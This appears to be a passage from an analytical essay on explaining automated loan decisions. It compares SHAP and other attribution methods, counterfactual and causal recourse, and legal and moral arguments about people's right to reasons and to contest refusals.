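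One argument for the conditional version is that the two lenders treat every existing applicant identically, and their intervened scores differ only because those scores use combinations of entries that no existing applicant has. A model that learned from real applicants may behave erratically on such combinations, and a dishonest lender can exploit them to disguise what its model does. But unusual applicants do turn up, and one with an income of 30 and savings of 25 would score 80 with the first lender and 60 with the second. The intervened version seems right for a refused customer who asks what the program did, as Chen and colleagues also concluded. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what they can infer about an applicant from an entry.

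The two versions can give the same Shapley values even when inputs depend on each other, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, states that they always differ in that case. Income and savings are perfectly dependent here, and both versions give −20 and −20 for the first lender. The customer can't tell from these numbers which question they answer.

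### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The survey traces disagreements like these to five choices:

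- what it means for an input to be absent;
- which case to compare with;
- which path to follow from that case to the actual one;
- which altered copies count as nearby;
- how to pass credit back through the layers of a network.

LIME and SHAP differ in some of these choices, so their scores would differ even if both methods worked perfectly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, and that researchers should report their choices along with the scores.

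This goes a little too far, because some answers are wrong once someone has specified the question. If a regulator asks whether changing the savings entry affects the second lender's score, the answer is no, and −20 is a bad answer however carefully the lender documents its method. Firms that run several methods also need to set a rule for choosing between them before they see the results. Otherwise they can send the customer whichever list looks best.

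### What the scores can't tell apart

Even with the comparison and the method fixed, very different rules can produce the same scores. Suppose the lender from the previous section, which refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, gets an applicant with both problems. We compare this applicant with an approved one who has neither, with an approval counted as 1 and a refusal as 0. Adding either problem first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding the other then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each problem a score of −½.

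Now suppose the lender refuses only people with both problems. Whichever problem is added first leaves the output at 1, and adding the other takes it to 0, so the scores are again −½ and −½.

This applicant has to fix both problems under the stricter rule, but fixing either one is enough under the milder rule. SHAP gives the same two numbers under both rules. Anyone with access to the program could find out which rule it uses by running it once more with one problem removed.

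Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that such failures are general. Their result covers any method that is complete and also linear, meaning that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a line from a reference case to the actual one, are both covered. For a reasonably rich class of models, such a method can do no better than random guessing on questions like whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. In the loan example, suppose a model's income term equals 30 at an income of 30 and averages 50 across the population. Income then scores −20, whether the term rises or falls just above 30. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

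Günther and colleagues ask a related question about how much an explanation adds to what the prediction already reveals. An applicant starts with a set of models the lender might be using. The applicant's score rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other applicants, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the score alone left possible.

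By this definition, intervened SHAP is completely uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. This holds even when the model is a sum of such trees with one input each, which is the kind of model SHAP describes best. The SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the last penny. A deep enough tree can give any finite sample of other people any predictions, using tiny branches that avoid those shared values, and still produce the same SHAP scores. The negative results extend to any finite number of explanations, so a customer couldn't solve the problem by collecting other people's letters.

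SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the tree has a known limit. Similarly, we can infer nothing about a differentiable model's other predictions from its slope at the applicant's position in general, but we can if there are known limits on how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change.

These are worst-case results. Training doesn't pick at random from all possible trees, and a customer may reasonably assume that the lender's model isn't made up of very narrow exceptions. The theorem for trees also assumes continuous inputs. Many inputs in credit files, such as whether someone owns a home, take only a few values, so many applicants share them. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid. But "informative" is a weak standard. In the proof for trees of limited depth, the sample has to be larger than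 the number of possible leaves, which is over a million for a depth of 20.

One of their negative results applies closely to the loan case. If two inputs always move together, so that all the data lie on a line, intervened SHAP can be uninformative even for simple grid functions, because the scores also depend on the model's output for combinations of input values that nobody has.

A lender should therefore send some guarantee about the model along with the scores. For example, a known limit on how sharply the score can change with income would let a customer infer what a slightly higher income would do.

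### Whether scores reveal what a model has learned

Knowing what is mathematically possible doesn't tell us how these methods behave on ordinary trained models. In one well-known success, an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier was partly relying on to recognise horses. Researchers took this as evidence that such methods reveal what a model relies on.

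In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that account. They trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. In the third, the training photographs had no watermarks. The researchers then ran five attribution methods on test images with and without the watermark.

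The classifiers trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their ability to rank dogs above cats, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue. The attributions barely reflected this reliance. Under all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was visible and about the average when it wasn't. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue during training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all, also highlighted the watermark.

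Classifiers trained without watermarks scored 0.85 instead of 0.90 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark evidently affected their output, so it was a model-level cause, and a method that highlights it isn't simply wrong. But that doesn't explain why the attributions hardly distinguish a classifier that uses the watermark to recognise dogs from one that has learned it is useless, which is the distinction a developer looking for shortcuts needs.

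The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the classifiers performed about as well. Yet for two of the five methods, one of them a version of SHAP for neural networks, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This may be partly because many implementations compare each picture with an image of zeros, which is black under one code and white under the other.

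All of these experiments used images and methods that work inside neural networks, so they don't show that SHAP gives misleading scores for a credit model with 30 named inputs, where nothing corresponds to a bright edge. They still weaken the case for trusting a method because it once highlighted something that turned out to matter, since that may also have been the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

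### A test on credit refusals

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, and researchers at Stanford ran the most directly relevant test for consumer lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they examined open-source tools and the products of seven companies. One task was to identify the factors behind individual applicants' refusals, which American lenders must state. Some tools reliably picked out inputs related to the model's refusals, even for complex models. But the tools varied in quality, none did best on everything, and the results also depended on how people used them.

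This is more encouraging for lenders than the impossibility theorems, but it doesn't contradict them. The theorems limit what someone can safely conclude from scores while knowing almost nothing about the model. FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers could run the models and check whether the named inputs mattered, the kind of direct testing Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A refused customer normally can't run such tests.

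The European Central Bank's banking supervision arm held workshops with 13 banks on their use of AI in credit and fraud detection. It found that the banks use explainability tools to check whether a model's outcomes are plausible, but have no shared understanding of what explainability is.

### Building causes into the scores

Several researchers have tried to improve attribution by adding causal knowledge. Causal Shapley values need a causal graph of the inputs and a way to sample the values the other inputs would take after an intervention. The scores depend heavily on the graph, as the last two rows of the table show, and the lender's records aren't enough to determine which causal account of income and savings is true. The sampling also becomes prohibitively slow with many inputs.

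Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the speed problem in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the inputs in a straight line from the reference case to the actual one and adds up the effect of each along the way. For the loan, it gives scores of −20 and −20. The causal version splits each input's movement into the part its causes explain and the remainder. An input gets credit for its own remainder and for the changes it causes in other inputs.

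For the refused applicant, this gives −40 for income and 0 for savings. Income lowers the total by 20 points directly and by another 20 through the drop in savings from 25 to 15, which leaves nothing to attribute to savings. An applicant with the same income but savings of 20 would get −40 for income and +10 for savings, because those savings are 5 above the usual level for that income and each unit counts double. This is quite an appealing way to describe someone who earns little and saves a lot.

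But causal Shapley values gave −30 and −10 for the same model, applicant and causal graph. These scores differ from the earlier ones because causal Shapley values also average in the order that sets savings before income. A correct causal graph therefore doesn't determine how to divide the credit, just as a correct causal model didn't determine which facts were actual causes.

Michiels and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a known causal model. It ranked the inputs by their true effects as well as causal Shapley values did, and cut the running time from hours to minutes. On simulated and real gene data, it was better than the older methods at finding the genes that drive the activity of others. But the user has to know the causal graph, at least approximately, and the graph can't contain loops. The method also assumes that whatever an input's causes don't explain is added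 to their effect. The model's output has to change smoothly, which excludes ordinary gradient-boosted trees because their output moves in steps. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, with 32% of uses.

Both causal methods can also give a score to an input that the model never uses, if that input affects one the model does use. In the bottom row of the table, for example, savings get a score of −20 even though the lender ignores them. Such a score is reasonable if the question is how the applicant's circumstances led to the refusal, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know which data the program used.

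Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, drop the lender's model and ask which inputs would change the real outcome. They define each input's intervention effect as the average outcome if someone set the input one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome if someone set it one below. This effect can rarely be measured directly from real data, so they generate artificial tables from causal models they wrote, calculate the true effects, and train a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone, without a causal graph from the user.

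FADO's results can differ sharply from SHAP's. Debt-collection calls, for example, might predict default extremely well because default causes them. SHAP would rank the calls high, but blocking them wouldn't help anyone repay. SHAP can also give a low score to an important cause if the model uses another input that carries its whole effect. On new artificial tables from simple linear models, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a baseline that uses plain correlation between input and outcome. When the linear models included hidden common causes, FADO's figure fell to 0.74, and it more often reported an effect where there was none.

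FADO still relies on causal assumptions, which are now in its training data. If several causal stories fit a table equally well, the network's best estimate is an average of their effects, weighted by how often similar stories appeared in training. The two stories about income and savings are an example. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that when relationships are linear and the random variation follows a bell curve, the data can't reveal which variable affects the other. The estimate then reflects the researchers' choice of training examples, and the lender has no obvious way to check whether those examples resemble its customers.

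A lender could use such estimates to examine whether savings help people repay, and so whether there is any basis for giving savings double weight. The estimates wouldn't explain why this applicant scored 60, because they describe population averages and don't depend on the lender's formula.

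## The view that a counterfactual statement is enough

A refused applicant who is given feature scores still has to work out what would have got them the loan. The lender could instead tell them, "If your savings had been 25, we would have approved you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations offer statements like this for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

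Each counterfactual statement names a small change that would have led to a different score if every other input had stayed the same. Firms don't disclose the model itself, partly because nobody can explain millions of parameters to a customer, and partly because they want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming the model.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future. A loan applicant who learns that a low income led to the refusal can check whether the lender recorded that income correctly. The paper promises only limited "advice" on what to change. The EU's Court of Justice has since said that one possible way to inform people is to tell them how different data would have changed the result.

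Counterfactual statements can also distinguish cases that feature scores can't. For an applicant with both a low income and a recent default, SHAP gave the same two scores whether the lender refuses people with either problem or only people with both. A counterfactual statement would include both problems in the first case and only one in the second.

### Searching for the smallest change

To find a statement, a program looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

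λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. Training a model is a similar search, except that it adjusts the model's weights instead of the data, so the same software can usually do both.

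In the loan example, f(x′) is I + 2S and the target is 80. The applicant could reach it with 20 more in income, 10 more in savings, or any mix where the extra income plus twice the extra savings equals 20. The distance measure determines which of these is closest.

| Distance measure | Closest applicant who scores 80 |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income 30, savings 25 |
| Sum of the squared changes | Income 34, savings 23 |
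| Sum of the squared changes, after dividing each change by how much that input usually varies | Income 40, savings 20 |
| Sum of the changes, after dividing each by how much that input usually varies | Tie between all the mixtures |

Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure as a first choice. Counterfactuals found with it tend to change only a few inputs, which keeps the statement short. But for this lender the options are equally distant under this measure, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Savings vary half as much as income in this population, so a unit of savings counts as twice the distance, but it also adds twice as many points.

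Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. When they used unscaled squared changes, one student would have needed an undergraduate average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the recommended measure, that student's undergraduate average stays the same and the exam score rises from 18.3 to 34.9.

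For both black students in the example, the counterfactual statement also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' statements came from the same network, but none of them mentioned race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an attribute's absence from a statement is not evidence that the model ignores it.

The search is less useful for photographs because it tends to find changes that flip the label but are too small for anyone to see. Other researchers study such changes as a way of attacking classifiers. Wachter and colleagues accept that the altered case has to be realistic as well as close. They don't think counterfactuals will reliably explain decisions about images until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic.

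### Who chooses the statement

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different statements, because the closest change isn't always the most helpful one. But the lender will normally choose which statements they get.

The lender's interests may differ from the applicant's. Telling applicants that savings of 25 would have been enough might encourage them to borrow from relatives, so a cautious lender may prefer to mention income. A lender whose model depends on something embarrassing can choose statements that leave it out, and this selection could mislead even if every statement is true of the model.

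In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. An applicant with no prospect of a raise could then ask about savings instead. This seems an improvement, but the limit matters to the lender. If the system returns scores, an applicant who guesses that the rule is a weighted sum can work out both weights from two queries and the score they already have. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would slow this down.

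### From a statement to advice

Suppose the lender chooses "an income of 50 with savings of 15", and the applicant treats it as advice. Because savings rise with income, a raise to 40 would be enough. To match the lender's statement exactly, the applicant would have to earn 50 and keep their savings from rising.

Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the situation it describes only if the changed inputs don't affect other inputs. If income drives savings, "savings of 25" meets this condition and "an income of 50" doesn't. Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the search for the closest applicant with a search for the cheapest action:

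minimise cost(A), subject to the model approving the applicant who results from action A

The structural causal model determines the applicant's features after a raise, using the same three steps as before. If the raise is δ, the applicant has an income of 30 + δ and savings of half that, so the score is 60 + 2δ. The score reaches 80 when δ is 10.

This method also has to represent the action correctly. An intervention normally replaces a variable's equation, but someone who receives money from a cousin doesn't stop saving out of their salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore add such a gift to whatever the equation gives. Suppose our applicant gets a raise of 4 and a gift of 6. Savings are then 17 + 6 = 23, and the score is 34 + 2 × 23 = 80. Fixing savings at 15 + 6 = 21 would give a score of 76 and wrongly predict a refusal.

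On a German credit dataset, the plain method's advice to a 32-year-old man was to wait six years before borrowing. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. For 50 rejected people, the plain advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal advice can never take more effort than the plain advice, because the causal method minimises effort over every feasible action, including those the plain method recommends. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on the researchers' assumed causal graph and on how they weighted a year of waiting.

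The main difficulty is again getting the causal model. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a later method can use the causal graph alone to find actions that will probably work. Sometimes no action of the chosen kind works. In the example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* where a lender compares income with spending, no raise is enough if spending rises as fast as income.

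Even a correct causal model describes the applicant as they were on the day of the refusal. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* compares reapplying to retaking an exam. A student who fails and then goes to office hours has much the same ability two weeks later, but may have slept better or worse before the retake. Our applicant may get the raise to 40 and then have to spend 3 on a broken boiler, which leaves savings at 17 and the score at 74, so the lender refuses again. The paper proposes learning from records of the same people before and after they act. Lenders may well have such records for customers who reapply.

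### Advice that improves the real outcome

Both the plain method and causal recourse test only whether the lender's model will approve the loan. They therefore count borrowing 10 from a cousin as a success, even if it does nothing to help the applicant repay.

König and colleagues proposed improvement-focused recourse in 2022 to deal with this. It looks for the cheapest action that makes the good outcome itself, here repayment, sufficiently probable:

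minimise cost(A), subject to P(repays | action A, what we know about the applicant) ≥ γ

This rules out actions that only change signs of the outcome. In a Covid screening model, for example, the method recommends vaccination rather than cough drops, which only hide a symptom. If savings are only a sign of caution, the method won't recommend borrowing from the cousin.

The approach also guarantees a minimum chance of acceptance, provided the model still predicts accurately after people act. If the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above t, an applicant whose action gives them a chance γ of repaying will be approved with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that minimum is 0.9.

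In a simulation of hiring programmers, the plain and causal methods recommended only changes to applicants' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Almost none of the applicants who followed this advice became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, which worked but took more effort. König and colleagues assumed that the causal model was correct, so these results show how well the method works with knowledge that a lender rarely has.

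Some applicants may reasonably prefer the easier option, since they asked only for a loan. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable. Advice about improvement can also hide a model's faults. If a screening system wrongly associates a person's country of origin with infection, telling that person to get vaccinated doesn't reveal the error, so König and colleagues would also show them counterfactuals about the model.

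### Whether the advice still works later

Lenders retrain their models on data that includes people who followed their advice. If many applicants borrow money to increase their savings, savings will predict repayment less well, and the lender may reduce the weight it gives savings. If that weight falls from 2 to 1.5 and the pass mark stays the same, an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 25 will score 67.5 and be refused, even though they did what the lender told them.

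*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two cases. In the first, the advice is to change an effect of the quality being predicted. For example, GitHub activity is an effect of programming skill, but software can fake it. In the second, the decision or recommendation depends on such an effect, even if people then change only the causes of that quality.

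König, Fokkema and colleagues tested this with five kinds of simulated data and with a model of college admissions fitted to real data. In the admissions test, the acceptance rate after retraining fell by nearly 80% for people who followed plain or causal advice, but didn't change for those who followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the plain and causal methods always recommended gaming. The drop would be smaller where gaming is difficult.

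Their most worrying example involves advice that changes only a cause. Applicants for a programming job differ in autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and hidden from the employer. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but non-graduates are active only if they are qualified. The employer accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts all graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects non-graduates with no GitHub activity.

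Suppose the rejected applicants all get degrees. Their autonomy is at most 0.55, so only those between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of them, are now qualified. Their applications look the same as those of other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects every graduate, including people who never received any advice.

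The degree was still poor advice for these applicants, because being refused showed that they had low autonomy and would probably remain unqualified even with it. Someone who looked only at the average graduate would have recommended it. König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under some common conditions, such as when the hidden circumstances are drawn afresh each time a person applies. In their experiments, improvement-focused advice stayed valid even where they had no proof.

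*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the lender plan for these reactions. The lender publishes a model, predicts how people will respond to its advice, retrains on the predicted result, and repeats this until the model stops changing. The paper proves that the model does stop changing if people's responses aren't too strong. On credit data, accounting for causes produced models that gave people less reason to game them, for example by opening credit cards they don't need. However, the analysis assumes that the model is linear, that the causal effects are known, and that everyone follows the advice. The method also recommends the same change to every applicant, so it is more useful for designing a scoring policy than for answering one person's question.

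Wachter and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They suggested that a lender could keep using the same model for a given person, or promise in a contract to approve them if they met the stated conditions within a fixed period. Such a promise would protect the applicant who borrows from a cousin, but the lender would have to approve a loan it had no good reason to make. König and colleagues call this a binding commitment to misclassification. Lenders are therefore likely to make such promises only about changes that affect repayment, and identifying those changes requires the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues hoped to do without.

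### What the statement is true of

Defenders of the plain counterfactual can reply that most of these objections concern advice, which is only one of its three purposes. "With recorded savings of 25 and a recorded income of 30, our model would have approved you" is a claim about the lender's program, and anyone with access can check it by running the program once. Its truth doesn't depend on how income and savings affect each other, or on whether savings help people repay.

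Wachter and colleagues make this point with a comparison to human beliefs. If someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, they would trust the person less with a different birthday. This explains their trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, add that people who ask about a particular decision want an everyday explanation, which needs to cite no more than the causal relationships among the model's own variables. Karimi, by contrast, demands the true causal model even for explanations of particular decisions.

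The defenders are right about what happened inside the program. They also have good reason to treat the inputs as independent when someone is checking their file for mistakes. If a clerk types the wrong savings figure, the recorded income doesn't change, so the plain counterfactual exactly describes the effect of correcting the entry. A theory of how people save would only get in the way. Wachter and colleagues doubt that firms could build an accurate causal model of variables such as pregnancies, age and body mass index, let alone explain it to the public. Karimi and colleagues also think plain counterfactuals are useful for auditing data and models, though they prefer to call them "contrastive" explanations.

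The reply doesn't make the statement reliable advice. Wachter and colleagues admit that changing one thing, such as a career, may change others and make the counterfactual a poor guide. A lender could avoid much of the confusion by labelling the counterfactual "the entries we would have approved" instead of "what you should do", but many applicants will still want to know what to do.

The statement also gives little information about the model. An applicant who learns that savings of 25 would have been enough doesn't learn that savings of 22 with an income of 36 would also have been enough. With the formula, they could have worked that out. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may be insufficient when people need to understand how a system works, and that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to show whether it is fair.

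## The view that people are owed reasons and grounds for challenge

A lender that took 20 points off the score of every applicant born on a Tuesday could give a complete and true causal account of its refusals. It could publish the formula and tell each applicant what they would have scored if born on another day of the week. Applicants would then know exactly what had produced the decision, but they could still object that being born on a Tuesday is not a good reason to lower their score.

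A more legal and moral view of explanation holds that institutions owe people reasons why a decision was right, and grounds for having it revoked if it was wrong. This view shares an aim with much existing research. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most work on explainable AI already aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified.

### Describing a rule and defending it

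Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can make sense of its rules, even with full access to them, so it needs a description people can understand. A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't see why they should hold, and then it needs an account of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that American credit laws, the European data protection rules and the technical methods all deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

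Suppose a model learns that people who apply for loans late at night default more often. Anyone can understand this rule, but it might reflect something real about borrowers or an accident in the data, or it might just penalise people who work shifts.

Most people would judge such a rule by intuition. Selbst and Barocas think intuition can identify obviously good or bad rules but fails where machine learning is most valuable, which is in finding true patterns that nobody would have thought of. Those patterns seem strange rather than right or wrong. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, because a record of careful work can sometimes justify a rule that intuition can't assess. This record would probably help an auditor or a court more than a refused applicant, and a careful developer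 can still produce a bad rule.

### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people dealing with powerful institutions have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, especially in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. Vredenburgh argues that the interest is important enough, and the burden of protecting it tolerable enough, to support a right to explanation. The right covers causal explanations and normative ones, which concern whether the rules are justified.

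Huang and Grote discuss one of Vredenburgh's cases, Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. His complaint depended on the causal claim that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

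Critics object that a right to explanation demands more openness of algorithms than anyone expects of human institutions. This objection has some force for employers, who often tell rejected candidates very little, but less for courts and public authorities, which often have to give reasons anyway. Other critics doubt that laypeople have the statistical knowledge to use an explanation. This worry is more serious, and Behm's case does nothing to remove it.

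### Reasons for the person who decides

The person who acts on a model's output needs reasons too. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical personnel manager, Herbert, whose hiring software recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and follows its advice. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way to know he is discriminating against her. On a standard philosophical view, people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. So Herbert isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is.

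In a second version, Herbert has put April among his top three candidates and the software hasn't. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that a recommendation without reasons is pointless when the manager agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he doesn't. The first claim is overstated, since agreement from a reliable source should make Herbert more confident, but the second seems right whenever he has no track record to compare.

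They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against a decision, from motivating reasons, which are whatever the decider relied on, true or false. Herbert needs to know the software's motivating reasons and how much weight each had. He can then check whether he disputes the information it used or how that information counted in the decision.

A counterfactual explanation often leaves this unclear. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and the software would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The software may have treated the bribe as evidence against April's honesty, or it may just have stopped counting Yale in her favour, and the counterfactual is true either way. Herbert might accept one of these reasons and reject the other, so he still doesn't know whether to overrule the software.

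### Discovery and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, goes further and argues that consumers need "justifiable AI" more than explainable AI. The argument rests on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which covers the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on law and evidence, not to describe what happened in their brain during the hearing. A judge who consults an expert also can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard.

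A justification for refusing a loan would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision. It would leave out formulas and weights. Górski reports that lawyers who were shown passages of text highlighted by tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret them.

Such a letter to our applicant might read, "We count savings double because customers with little saved are much more likely to miss payments after losing a job. Your bank statement shows savings of 15." The applicant could challenge either part, for example if the figure is wrong or if they have insurance against losing their job. Still, Górski is too quick to dismiss formulas, since this lender's is short enough to check by hand.

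### Whether a justification is a rationalisation

Górski describes justification as external and persuasive, and suggests that language models could write it from the case file and the output of explanation tools. The result would be "seemingly convincing", and added logical rules would guard against invented facts.

One objection is that an explanation can contain only true facts and still give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode. A language model could write them a letter that blames their savings and describes those savings accurately. The applicants would then waste their effort answering a reason that played no part in the decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency, and a letter written without consulting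 the model at all would be worse.

The comparison with judges doesn't answer the objection, because the actual cause of a decision matters whenever that cause might have been improper. If a judge took a bribe, the losing side would want a new trial no matter how well argued the written opinion was.

Baum and colleagues give a better answer. They require a reason explanation to refer to information that actually contributed to the output "and not to confabulations", though it may select the most relevant reasons, as people do when they explain themselves. On this view, a justification needs a causal claim, that the system relied on a certain fact, and adds a normative claim, that this fact is a good reason for the decision. An auditor can usually test the causal claim by changing the input and running the model again, while the normative claim is open to argument. Vredenburgh similarly demands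 both causal and normative explanations.

The reply is only as strong as our ability to check the causal claim. Baum and colleagues admit that nobody can read reasons directly off a large neural network, and they suggest reading them off a simpler approximation, like the one LIME builds. The stated reasons are then only as faithful to the network as the approximation is.

### Two standards for a correct decision

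Applicants don't have to rely on the lender's sincerity if they can show that the decision itself was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what would show this. They hold decision-makers to the decision-makers' own standards and define three decisions about each person:

- The normatively correct decision matches the fact that the decision-maker cares about. If Y = 1 means that an applicant will repay, a lender should approve exactly when Y = 1.
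- The epistemically correct decision is the best one given the person's features x. The lender approves if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays and τ is the risk threshold the lender has chosen.
- The actual decision uses a model's estimate of that probability and the features on record, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose a lender's threshold for approving a loan is an 80% chance of repayment, and people with an applicant's features repay 90% of the time. Approving the loan is epistemically correct. If the applicant then has an accident and defaults, the approval was normatively incorrect, even though the lender made no mistake with the information it had.

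"Normative" here refers only to the principles the lender has adopted, whether or not they are good ones. By design, the framework doesn't cover complaints about the principles themselves, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the lender shouldn't consider age at all.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many people assume that an explanation plus common sense can expose a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example that looks ideal for doing so. They trained a decision tree on German credit data and let it overfit. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's output also indicated that asking for more improved the applicant's chances.

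This is absurd, but it doesn't prove that the applicant should have got the loan. The mistake might be the approval at 1,382.

Their first theorem generalizes the point. If two very similar people deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. The refused person therefore can't use the explanation alone to show that the refusal was the error.

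A simple example shows how this can happen. Applicants differ in one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model estimates the chance as 2x for x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for x of 0.5 or more, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused with an estimate of 0.4, while a neighbour at 0.26 is approved with an estimate of 0.52. The applicant has found a real error, but it is in the neighbour's favour, because both should have been refused.

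The second theorem concerns LIME. Suppose the chance of repaying rises with some feature, but LIME gives that feature a negative weight. If LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. This is a weaker result, because wrong estimates don't always lead to wrong decisions. For example, at x = 0.6 the model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise, but the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

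The third theorem covers Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. If an anchor guarantees refusal for people who, by a correct rule of thumb, have sufficient grounds for approval, and the anchor and the rule overlap enough, there is again an error somewhere nearby. In the counterexample, the model rightly approves an applicant at 0.55. The anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75, approve", and the correct rule is "below 0.5, refuse". The two conflict over people just below 0.5, a group that doesn't include this applicant.

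That detail limits what the theorem shows. If a refused applicant meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval, the refusal is wrong, and proving it requires no anchor. Such a condition is hard to find. A very high salary may look sufficient until the lender learns about the applicant's debts.

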